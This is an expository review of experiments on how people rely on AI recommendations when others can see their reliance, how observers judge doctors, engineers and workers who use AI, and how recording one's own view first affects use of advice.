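The rule also limits how much harm a penalty can do. A worker who follows it never gives up a switch that is worth more to her than λ. If λ is 0.10 and she makes four fewer switches per 100 images, she loses at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

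### Fewer switches and more mistakes

Making workers' reliance on the AI visible lowered the share of all images on which they switched to its answer from 30.5% to 26.2%, and raised the share on which they overrode it from about 17% to about 21%. On slightly more than half of the images, the worker and the AI agreed from the start. When they disagreed, workers switched 64% of the time if their reliance was private and 56% of the time if it was visible.

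Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This fall and the fall in reliance were both statistically significant at the 1% level and steady over the 50 images.

Even the private group underused the AI. Workers who switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would have been right about 85% of the time. The private group scored about six points below that, and the public groups scored 8.6 points below. Visibility accounts for 2.7 of those 8.6 points, or a little under a third, and ordinary discounting accounts for the rest. In the private group, 24.7% of workers beat the AI's 85%, compared with 18.5% in the public groups, although a few of them were probably lucky, since each worker saw only 50 images.

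Almog's workers knew from the beginning what the specialist would see, so those in the public groups may have tried harder on their first answers and needed the AI less. They did spend about two seconds longer on those answers than the private group, which took 21 seconds. But they were right 56.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% in the private group, and that difference could easily be chance.

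The public workers also didn't become better at choosing which recommendations to reject. They were as accurate as private workers when they followed the AI and less accurate when they didn't. Almog ran a simulation that reversed 14% of the private group's switches at random. With these reversals, the AI improved the group's accuracy between first and final answers by 20.4 percentage points, down from 23.8 in the real data and almost the same as the 20.3 points in the public groups. The switches that public workers didn't make would therefore have improved accuracy about as much as the average switch.

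This result doesn't fit the threshold rule well. Workers who followed the rule would have given up the switches they were least sure about, which would have reduced their accuracy least. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and reliance by 4.3 points, a loss of about 0.63 correct answers for each switch given up. A worker following the rule would accept that loss only if λ were at least 0.63, meaning she expected the specialist to treat a switch as nearly two-thirds as bad as a wrong answer. The estimates have wide margins of error, but a specialist instructed to predict accuracy seems unlikely to penalize switches so heavily.

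Two other explanations seem more plausible. The images were so blurred that workers may have had little idea which of their first answers were right, so the answers they kept were no better than the others. Or they may have wanted their record to show less reliance and rejected recommendations without thinking much about which ones. In either case, the rule correctly predicts that visibility lowers reliance but greatly understates the damage.

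Workers in the experiment gave up correct answers to look less dependent on the AI, even though they knew the HR specialist could see each worker's accuracy over 50 images. This also weakens the objection that nobody would override an AI for show in front of a manager who can measure accuracy directly.

### A reassurance that failed

Workers may fear that relying on the AI will look bad because the evaluator knows nothing else about them. Almog tested this idea by adding a message for the third group, saying that the specialist had been assured that all candidates had a good record on Upwork. Almog expected these workers to rely on the AI more than the ordinary public group but less than the private one.

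Workers who saw the reassuring message did not rely on the AI more than those in the ordinary public group. Compared with the private group, reliance was 4.0 percentage points lower in the ordinary public group and 4.6 points lower in the reassured group, and accuracy was 2.8 and 2.6 points lower, respectively. Workers spent longer on the screen with the message, so they probably read it. Several said later that it raised the specialist's expectations of them, and that they tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less.

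With about 150 people in each group, the comparison is not very precise. The message probably did not remove the effect of visibility, but it could have reduced the fall in reliance by as much as half without the experiment detecting it. The message also addressed only the workers' past record. Promising them that the specialist would ignore their reliance on the AI, or think well of it, might have worked better.

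### What the workers were afraid of showing

Workers might worry that following the AI makes them look lazy, unskilled or unsure of themselves. To find out which, Almog used the public feedback that employers leave on a freelancer's Upwork profile. After the task, each worker chose one of three statements for the company to include in that feedback. The statements described the worker as hard-working, highly skilled at such tasks, or confident in their own judgement. The choice mattered because future employers could read the feedback.

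Workers in the public groups also learned that their feedback would show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. Their choices were different from the private group's:

| Statement chosen | Private group | Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Highly skilled | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confident in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Almog concludes that workers fear that relying heavily on AI will make them seem unsure of their own judgement. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated how important it was to show employers traits such as effort and confidence. They ranked effort first and confidence last for work in general, but confidence first and effort last for work with AI. This fits the signalling argument, in which workers override AI recommendations to show confidence.

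This doubling is weaker evidence than it looks. Almog reminded the public groups that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, and that their chosen statement could help with this. Some workers may have picked the statement that best addressed the worry they had just read about. Even with this reminder, the share choosing confidence rose by only 14 percentage points, and effort was still the most popular choice.

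The university's ethics committee was concerned that the plan to publish workers' reliance on AI could harm them, so Almog asked the workers whether they objected. About 30% did, and he left the information out of everyone's feedback.

### How workers rated each other

Almog invited 140 workers back for the second job, and 135 accepted. Before starting, those from the public groups took the specialist's role. Each rated 20 real profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100, seeing only each worker's accuracy and reliance on AI in the first job. Almog would then pair the rater with one of these workers, most likely one they had rated highly, and pay the rater 25 cents for each correct answer that worker gave in the second job. Raters therefore had a reason to care only about how accurate each worker would be.

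The 93 raters nevertheless marked people down for following the AI. On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by one point and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. For example, a worker who was right 90% of the time and switched on 60% of images would score slightly lower than one who was right 80% of the time and switched on 30%. Almog also analysed each rater separately and found a statistically significant effect of reliance for 70 of them, which was negative for all but one.

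In the threshold rule, these ratings correspond to a λ of 0.36. A worker who expected the specialist to judge like her colleagues should have kept any answer she was more than 49% sure of. This penalty is severe but still well below the 0.63 needed to explain the accuracy that public workers gave up.

The public workers' caution therefore probably lowered their scores even by their colleagues' standards. Their reliance was 4.3 points lower than the private group's, which would add about 1.5 points to a typical score, but their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, which would subtract 2.7.

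It is harder to say whether the raters were wrong to penalise reliance. Suppose two workers both get 80% of their answers right, one after switching on 20% of images and the other after switching on 50%. The first gave better answers without help, while the second took more of the AI's good advice. Both qualities would be useful in another session with the same AI. Accuracy over 50 images is also a noisy measure, so reliance might help predict future accuracy, but it isn't obvious whether more reliance would predict higher or lower accuracy. *Barriers to AI Adoption* does not report whether workers who relied more in the first job were less accurate in the second, and such a test would have been imprecise because the second job had only ten images per person.

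Almog suggests that workers expected a penalty because they would have imposed one themselves, but the experiment may have helped create that attitude. All the raters had already read that heavy reliance might worry employers and had worked under an evaluator who could see their reliance. Workers in the private group, who had experienced neither, did not do the rating task. Almog also does not analyze how the HR specialist's own scores depended on reliance, so the workers may have feared a penalty that this specialist never imposed.

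### A video call with nothing riding on it

Workers in the Upwork experiment wanted a second job and may also have disliked the thought of being judged. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed the first motive. He recruited 220 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave them the same task with the same AI. They earned $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer was right on one image chosen at random.

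Afterwards, everyone had to join a video call of one or two minutes, with the camera on, to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew beforehand that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Almog hosted every call and followed a script, and participants only had to listen. The review could not affect anyone's pay, but ignoring good advice made a participant less likely to win the bonus.

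The effects were almost the same as on Upwork.

| | Upwork, reliance hidden | Upwork, reliance visible | Prolific, no review | Prolific, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

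Participants again gave up about 0.6 correct answers for every switch they avoided. Almog estimates that they rejected recommendations that were 85% accurate and kept first answers that were right only about 25% of the time.

Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. Of those who expected a review, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group. Some participants apparently knew they were holding back, which fits better with wanting a lower number on their record than with trusting their own answers. However, they may have answered modestly because they were about to discuss their AI use with a stranger.

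Holding back cost participants little, since a fall of 2.7 percentage points in accuracy reduced the expected value of a $5 bonus by about 14 cents. People who will give up 14 cents to avoid a little awkwardness may not risk a patient's health for the same reason, so the experiment can't show how strong the motive would be when mistakes are serious.

Reliance fell by about the same amount with a job at stake as without one, so career concerns may add little to the effect of discomfort alone. But the audiences were too different to be sure. Prolific participants expected to meet their evaluator face to face, while the Upwork specialist saw anonymous profiles and never met anyone. If discomfort does explain most of the effect, people would still rely less on AI when others could see their reliance, even if their employer stopped rewarding or punishing it.

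### Which people respond most

The two experiments produced different results on ethnicity. On Prolific, the review lowered white participants' use of the AI by 0.8 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among participants from ethnic minorities, use of the AI fell by 9.6 points more than among white participants, and accuracy fell by about four points more. Asian participants used the AI the most of any group when they expected no review and the least when they expected one. On Upwork, Almog found no evidence that the effect differed by ethnicity, although that experiment had twice as many participants.

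The Upwork result is probably more reliable. The Prolific comparison was exploratory and included only about 84 people from minorities, split between two conditions, so the figures for any single ethnic group come from very few people. Both results could also be right. People who expect others to stereotype them may worry more on a video call, where the researcher can see their face, than when an evaluator sees an anonymous profile. An experiment that varied whether evaluators could see participants' faces would help settle this.

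Neither experiment found that men and women responded differently. Age made no clear difference on Prolific, nor did education, previous earnings or number of past jobs on Upwork. The signalling argument might predict a larger effect among experienced workers, who should have a better idea of their own ability. Comparing workers by experience is a weak test of this, though, because someone can complete a hundred annotation jobs without learning how good they are at recognising blurred photographs.

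### How far the results apply

Almog preregistered his hypotheses for both experiments, and the second found much the same effect as the first with different people and a different audience. But he ran both, with the same images, AI and screens, and no independent replications appear to exist yet.

A more serious limit is that the AI was more accurate than every worker, so almost any fall in reliance would make decisions worse. If an overseer knows things the AI doesn't, or accepts its recommendations too readily, visibility could lower her reliance, as it did on Upwork, but improve her accuracy.

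Workers also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, so the screens made every switch an explicit concession. Many real tools show the recommendation alongside the case, so when the overseer and the AI agree, an evaluator can't tell whether she deferred to it or reached the same view on her own.

People outside an experiment may be able to hide their use of AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, describes earlier research in which many workers did so. Freelancers have a particular reason to hide it because they depend on clients' reviews. Almog's software recorded every switch, so his workers could protect their image only by switching less. Without such a record, a worker who is afraid of looking dependent on AI may use it just as much but not disclose it.

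Almog argues that the effect would be larger in ordinary workplaces, where managers judge people on vaguer criteria and colleagues know each other. That is plausible, but other features of ordinary work could make the effect smaller. A manager who has known a radiologist for ten years has better evidence of her skill than her override rate, and a radiologist who rejects a correct recommendation risks much more than a 30-minute job. No experiment has yet compared these influences in a long-term job.

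### When visibility increases the use of AI

Under the threshold rule, people rely on AI more if they think their observers will approve. Bail judges, who decide whether defendants must stay in jail until trial, may be an example, since in some parts of the United States they have to win elections to keep their posts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

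This result is not directly comparable to Almog's, because an election raises both public attention and the judge's personal stakes, and Angelova and colleagues could not vary one without the other. Voters may also care more about whether a judge releases dangerous people than about how often she agrees with an algorithm. Judges who wanted to seem tough would detain more high-risk defendants, and so would appear to follow the algorithm more when it recommended detention.

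Some technology companies have made AI use a mark of status. In May 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. The leaderboard counted tokens, the small pieces of text that companies use to measure AI use. Amazon had told staff that their usage would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it. At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's head of personnel had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation that year.

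A software engineer at Microsoft said they inflated their token count because they didn't want others to see them using too little AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry. They had no interest in reaching the top of the leaderboard. Almog found the same kind of concern, but it had the opposite effect here because these employees believed their observers wanted to see more AI use.

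These are journalists' reports, not experiments, and they describe how much people use AI rather than how much they trust it. An employee can run a chatbot on pointless tasks without changing any decision to match its advice. Employers' attitudes are also changing quickly. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, reports that the consulting firm Accenture recently asked employees to stop using AI for simple tasks because of the cost. Almog collected his data in mid-2025, and workers who now expect praise for using AI might respond differently to the same experiment.

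Managers can also encourage people to follow an AI without making their reliance visible. Almog mentions a field experiment by Grimon and Mills in child protection, in which managers urged staff to consult an algorithm in team meetings and trained them to recognize what information they had that the algorithm lacked. Staff worked well with the algorithm, though the training may have helped as much as the managers' open approval. The clothing retailer Zara gave its managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their own pricing decisions. According to IESE, a business school, the managers who had most often overridden Zara's pricing tool then followed it more.

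## How observers judge people who follow AI

Almog's freelancers relied less on a good AI when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, apparently because they expected the evaluator to mark them down. Experiments in medicine, office work and software engineering show that observers often think less of people who use AI, especially when the observers know little else about them. But most of these experiments compare a person who uses AI with one who doesn't, and an overseer's choice is slightly different. When a hospital installs an AI to read X-rays, it decides that its radiologists will use it, and the radiologist decides whether to accept its recommendation on a particular scan. There is less evidence on how observers judge the radiologist's decision, and it is mixed.

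### Doctors rating a colleague

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, to rate a fictional doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the doctor used no AI, used generative AI (a system like ChatGPT) to check a decision, or used it as the main tool for making the decision.

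| Average rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's experience of care (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered ratings of the doctor's clinical skill by about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for a small change to a written scenario. Presenting the AI as a check on the doctor's own view reduced the penalty to about 0.6 standard deviations. The clinicians weren't hostile to the technology, rating its usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, and at 4.96 for a version customised to their own institution.

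A radiologist who records her own reading before she sees the AI's is more like the doctor who uses AI as a check, so the smaller penalty is a better estimate of what she might face. Even that estimate may be too high, because the clinicians volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. They also answered in August and September 2024, when fewer of them would have had much experience using AI at work.

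### Patients choosing a doctor

The public imposes a smaller penalty on doctors who use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictional family doctors that were identical except that some said the doctor used AI. On a five-point scale, people rated the doctor's competence at 3.85 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis (0.22 standard deviations lower) and 3.58 when it said the doctor used AI to choose treatments (0.30 lower). Willingness to book an appointment fell further, from 3.61 to 3.16 for diagnostic AI, or 0.40 standard deviations.

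Ratings of competence also fell to 3.71 when the doctor used AI only for administration. A doctor who uses AI for paperwork isn't deferring to it on medical decisions, so at least part of the penalty must have another cause. People may worry about privacy, for example, or expect less time with the doctor.

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 1,030 US adults in November 2025. The penalty for competence was larger, at nearly half a standard deviation, and people were also less willing to follow the treatment plan of a doctor who used AI. But the comparison had changed too. The other advertisements now promised that the doctor never used AI, which some patients may find attractive, so the larger penalty doesn't show that opinion had hardened over the year. *Public Perceptions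 of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* summarises an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 US adults, which also found the most trust in a doctor who explicitly did not use AI.

The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference to the penalty. Among the people judging, those under 45 seemed to penalise AI use more than older people did. That comparison was exploratory, but it gives some reason to doubt that the penalty will vanish as a generation used to AI grows up.

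An advertisement probably exaggerates the importance of AI, because it gives patients so little other information about the doctor.

### Employees and engineers

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants that office workers expect others to judge them more harshly for using AI, and that others do. In the first experiment, as described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace.

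In the second experiment, about 1,200 people rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help at all. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent of the three groups, so needing help doesn't fully explain the low ratings. The penalty for using AI didn't depend on the employee's age, sex or occupation.

In a third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. They knew their own pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate performed, so they had a reason to judge accurately. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose a daily user. Both groups had the same task and information, so at least one must have misread that information.

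Gai, Hou and Tu found that software engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated programmers as less competent when they believed the programmers had used AI (reported in Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). Only 41% of the company's engineers had tried its AI coding assistant after a year. The researchers showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied whether its supposed author had used AI. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 for an author working alone, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Their ratings of the code itself barely changed (6.90 and 7.02). They apparently thought the work was equally good but gave the AI some of the credit.

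The penalty for using AI was about twice as large for women (0.83 points) as for men (0.41 points). It came entirely from engineers who hadn't adopted the assistant themselves. Men who hadn't adopted it penalized women who used AI by 1.79 points.

In a separate survey of 919 engineers, few expected their manager to think less of their coding ability for using AI. Women's average agreement that this would happen was 1.96 on a seven-point scale, and men's was 1.75. Only 33% of those who expected a large penalty had adopted the AI assistant, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none. Fear of judgement may explain the difference, but people who dislike a tool for other reasons may also assume that their managers dislike it.

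So the office workers were right to expect a penalty, and many of the engineers may have been too relaxed about it. But in the experiment their colleagues imposed the penalty, and their managers might have judged differently.

### Where the penalty disappears

If only people who don't use AI penalise others for using it, the penalty should be hard to find in a company where nearly everyone uses it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. Of the 447 engineers who took part, 97.8% said they used AI to write code. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, and a note with each piece stated whether its author had used AI.

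The engineers rated AI users' competence 0.03 points lower on a standardised scale, a difference indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). A penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company would have been about 0.28 points. The same engineers rated junior authors 0.18 points lower for identical code, so some information about the author did affect their ratings.

Participants may have missed the AI label, though. The author's job title appeared at the top of the page, but the AI disclosure was a single sentence in the note. Butler and colleagues didn't ask whether participants had noticed it. Some clearly had, because 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it. If many others overlooked it, the experiment would understate any penalty.

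The penalty also depends on the type of task. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, it disappeared when the job was digital and obviously suited to AI, such as writing personalised emails, and people thought AI users slightly better suited to the job. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes work by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, which found that people criticised using AI to write code much less than using it for social tasks.

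In medicine, AI can raise trust in a doctor if it leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine being patients at an eye clinic. In the second of two experiments, with 570 participants, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.17 out of 7 without AI, 5.51 when an AI highlighted features of the eye scan, and 4.87 when the AI suggested a diagnosis while the doctor was examining the scan. When the doctor made an assessment before seeing the suggested diagnosis, trust was 5.35, no worse than without AI.

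The rise to 5.51 needs confirmation, since the first experiment found no clear difference between highlighting and no AI. Most participants were also in their twenties, and many were students. But participants wrote that they worried about doctors relying on an AI that might be wrong, which plausibly explains the overall pattern. That worry gives patients a reason to object to a doctor who seems to have stopped thinking, but not to AI itself.

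Familiarity with AI doesn't always remove the penalty for using it. It seems to among engineers judging code, but the younger Americans who judged doctors more harshly for using AI were probably more familiar with it than older Americans were. Butler and colleagues also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who liked technology still trusted AI users less, though the difference was smaller. Engineers who use AI every day know what it does well in their own work, but a patient who uses a chatbot to write emails doesn't learn from that how well AI can diagnose illness.

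### Judging the decision to accept

Unlike these experiments, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, varied whether a person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. They asked 730 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. In every version, the doctor consulted a computer program that listed possible causes and recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. The doctor then either followed the recommendation or didn't.

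Participants were more satisfied with a doctor who followed the program. When the test was non-invasive, the difference was about 20 points on a 0-to-100 scale before participants knew what the patient had. After they found out, it was about 17 points if the disease was not serious and about 31 if it was. Participants were also more willing to recommend the doctor who followed the program to a relative.

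This result is consistent with the AI penalty, though it looks like the opposite. Every doctor in the experiment used the program, so the experiment can't show whether patients would have preferred one who didn't. A patient could think less of a doctor for consulting an AI and still want her to act on its warning once she has.

The experiment also doesn't separate following the AI from doing more for the patient. The doctor who followed the program ordered a test, and the one who didn't left a possible serious disease unchecked. People may have wanted the test, especially as they were more satisfied when the program recommended an invasive one. If the program had advised against testing, they might have preferred a doctor who overrode it. An experiment that varied both the AI's advice and the doctor's decision would settle this, and the answer would matter to an overseer whose AI often recommends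 doing less.

Observers who look at a whole record rather than a single case may judge people who follow AI more harshly. In Almog's rating task, all the workers had used the same AI, and raters still preferred those who had switched to its answers less often. Both results can hold because a patient wants the right decision about her own illness, while an evaluator is also judging how good the worker is and may suspect that someone who often defers has little to add.

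Observers give less credit for a correct decision when an AI recommended it. Nurek and Kostopoulou describe an experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo in which psychology students judged a doctor who reached the right diagnosis. The students rated the decision lower in quality if the doctor had followed a decision aid than if the scenario didn't mention one. When the diagnosis was wrong and harmed the patient, they saw the doctor as less negligent for having followed the aid.

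### When it is reasonable to think less of an AI user

Good work is weaker evidence of a person's skill if an AI helped produce it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) partly explain the penalty this way in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster on their early experiments. They say AI reduces the ability and effort that a good result requires, so observers can't tell how much of either went into it.

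A hypothetical example shows how large a penalty this can justify. Suppose half of engineers are highly skilled. Working alone, the highly skilled engineers write good code 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. With AI, these rates rise to 95% and 85%. An employer sees one good piece of code from an engineer and wants to predict whether the next will be good.

| What the employer saw | Chance the engineer is highly skilled | Chance the next piece is good without AI | Chance the next piece is good with AI |
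|---|---|---|---|
| Good code, written alone | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| Good code, written with AI | 53% | 71% | 90% |

The employer should think the AI user is 11 percentage points less likely to be highly skilled than the engineer who worked alone. But if the next job allows AI, that difference is worth only about one point of performance. If the engineer who worked alone keeps refusing to use AI, the AI user is the better choice by 14 points. An employer who penalizes the AI user can therefore be making a sensible estimate of unaided skill and still make a bad hiring decision.

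Sharing the credit with AI can't explain every penalty. In the example, the employer assumes an unknown engineer has a 50% chance of being highly skilled, and good work with AI never lowers that estimate. But the clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated the doctor who relied mainly on AI below the middle of the scale for skill, which is probably lower than they would rate an unknown colleague. They seem to have treated the choice to use AI as a sign of lower skill.

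That is reasonable only if less able doctors are more likely to make this choice, as in Dai and Singh's model, where the abler doctor skips a useful test to set herself apart. It stops being reasonable when everyone uses AI or when an employer requires it. Wang (2026), in *Inspired or entitled*, similarly argues that as AI use becomes ordinary in offices, observers learn less from knowing that a colleague uses it, and the quality of the work matters more. This could explain the result at Microsoft. It also suggests that observers should judge an overseer whose hospital requires her to use an AI less harshly than a doctor who chose to use one, although no experiment seems to have compared them directly.

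An overseer's unaided skill matters even if the AI is always available, because her job is to notice when it is wrong. A manager hiring someone to write code with AI can mostly ignore how well that person codes alone, but a manager hiring a radiologist to check an AI's X-ray readings can't ignore how well the radiologist reads X-rays alone. How rarely an overseer accepts the AI's recommendations is a poor measure of this skill. If the AI is right 95% of the time, an excellent radiologist and a careless one will both accept nearly all of its recommendations, and they will differ mainly in how they handle the 5% that are wrong.

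### Hiding the use of AI

People who expect a penalty for using AI can avoid it by keeping quiet. In Reif and colleagues' first experiment, participants who imagined using AI were less willing to tell others about their work methods. *Secret Use of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes people who don't mention their AI use but would admit it if asked from people who would deny it. A manager who asked directly would learn only about the first group's use.

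Because people may hide their AI use, Ling, Kale and Imas used an indirect method from psychology to measure it in *Underreporting of AI use*. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers', on the theory that people answer more honestly about others because the answer doesn't reflect on them. Students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves. KQED, a public broadcaster, puts the gap at 30 percentage points. Kale told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that students don't want their peers to think they can't do the work.

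Some of the gap may arise because students overestimate how much their peers use AI, so the true amount of hidden use could be well below 30 points. Students also have a reason to hide their AI use that most employees don't, since a university may treat it as cheating.

Attitudes at Microsoft were very different. The engineers in Butler and colleagues' study rated their comfort with others knowing they used AI to write code at 6.17 out of 7. But the researchers asking them worked for the same company, which sells AI tools. People who want to look good may under-report their AI use in one workplace and exaggerate it in another, as the Microsoft engineer who inflated a token count did. Surveys in either workplace can therefore mislead.

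Concealment also makes the penalty worse for people who admit using AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 employees use AI and only 20 admit it. The other 80 all appear to work alone, although 40 of them use AI. Observers will give those 40 too much credit for unaided skill, and the 20 who disclosed their use will look worse by comparison, which gives them a reason to stop disclosing it.

An overseer has less opportunity to hide her use of an official tool that records every recommendation and change, but she can still consult another AI in private. A radiologist who is unsure about the hospital system's recommendation might describe the case to a chatbot on her phone, follow its answer and record it as her own judgement. Her manager would take the chatbot's opinion for an independent human one, and would have no way of knowing that the two AI systems might share mistakes.

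## Stating one's own view before seeing the AI's

Many review procedures require an overseer to record her own answer before she sees the AI's, and Almog's experiments used the same order. This lets a manager see what the overseer thinks without the AI's influence. It also gives her a position she may want to defend, and if she later accepts a different answer from the AI, the record shows that she changed her mind. People who answer first tend to follow the AI less, both when it is right and when it is wrong. It is hard to say how much of this comes from concern about their standing, because the experiments on order did not also vary who was watching.

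An independent view reduces error most when the overseer and the AI are about equally accurate. Suppose both make unbiased estimates with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10. Averaging their estimates cuts the standard deviation of the final error to 7.1, and even a stubborn overseer who gives the AI a weight of only 0.3 cuts it to 7.6. But in the earlier example, where the AI's standard deviation was 5, adding her own view was only slightly better than copying the AI, and giving the AI a weight of 0.3 increased the error by far more than that. When the AI is much more accurate than the overseer, the stubbornness that comes from answering first can easily add more error than the independent view removes.

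### People without an opinion use advice better

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, paid students to estimate the calories in various foods. In the first of three experiments, with 67 students, one group saw the name of the food, gave an estimate, looked at five other people's estimates and then gave a final one. The other group saw a letter instead of the food's name, along with six people's estimates. These "blindfolded" students were off by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food.

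Advice helped the students who knew the food, whose first estimates had been off by 91. But they kept those estimates unchanged 52.5% of the time. Averaging two estimates picked at random would have given an error of 74, about what the students achieved with six.

Knowing what the food was, and so being able to form an opinion about it, seems to have been enough to increase students' errors, even if they didn't write down a first estimate. In the second experiment nobody wrote one down, and the errors were almost the same as in the first: 76 for students who knew the food and 66 for those who didn't.

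The third experiment reversed the usual order. Blindfolded students made an estimate from five other people's numbers, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They changed their estimates about 80% of the time and ended up off by 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the start. Both groups finished with the same kind of information, so the order made a difference. Learning the name also raised the blindfolded students' confidence from 44% to 60% but didn't make them more accurate.

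Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that the students were defending a commitment, since they worked alone at a computer, had no stake in the calorie content of rice, and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers prefer Yaniv's earlier explanation, that people know their own reasons best, but Trouche and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers is evidence against it.

The results probably exaggerate how much an overseer loses by forming a view first. The students had five or six advisers who were about as well informed as they were, so they should have given their own opinion only about a sixth of the weight. A radiologist with one equally accurate AI adviser should give her own view half the weight, and would lose less by favouring it. She may also have information about the patient that the AI lacks.

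Writing down an answer first may still make an overseer's final judgment less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that asking people to write an initial estimate before they received more information substantially reduced the accuracy of their final beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent. Their result is better evidence on the effect of writing than a comparison of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first two experiments, because those experiments used different students. However, in a similar experiment that Falk and Zimmermann (2011) describe in *Preferences for Consistency*, people gave their first estimate without knowing that more information was coming. An overseer who knows she can see the AI's answer next may be less committed to her own.

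### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before revealing the AI's answers, and could then revise it.

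| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |

The 91% and 89% look close partly because most findings are absent from most dogs, so the radiologists and the AI could agree on "absent" without influencing each other. The gap is wider for findings that the AI flagged, but it is small for flagged findings that needed urgent care (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more closely regardless of the AI's answer.

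The last two rows suggest that seeing the AI's answer immediately raises accuracy by about two percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by about four when it is wrong. At those rates, seeing the answer immediately improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right 94% of the time. But with so few radiologists, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. An answer counted as right if it agreed with at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists, so an AI that correctly detected something most of them had missed would have been marked wrong.

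The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 readings. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time. Almog's freelancers, who were not experts and knew how accurate their AI was, switched in more than half of their disagreements.

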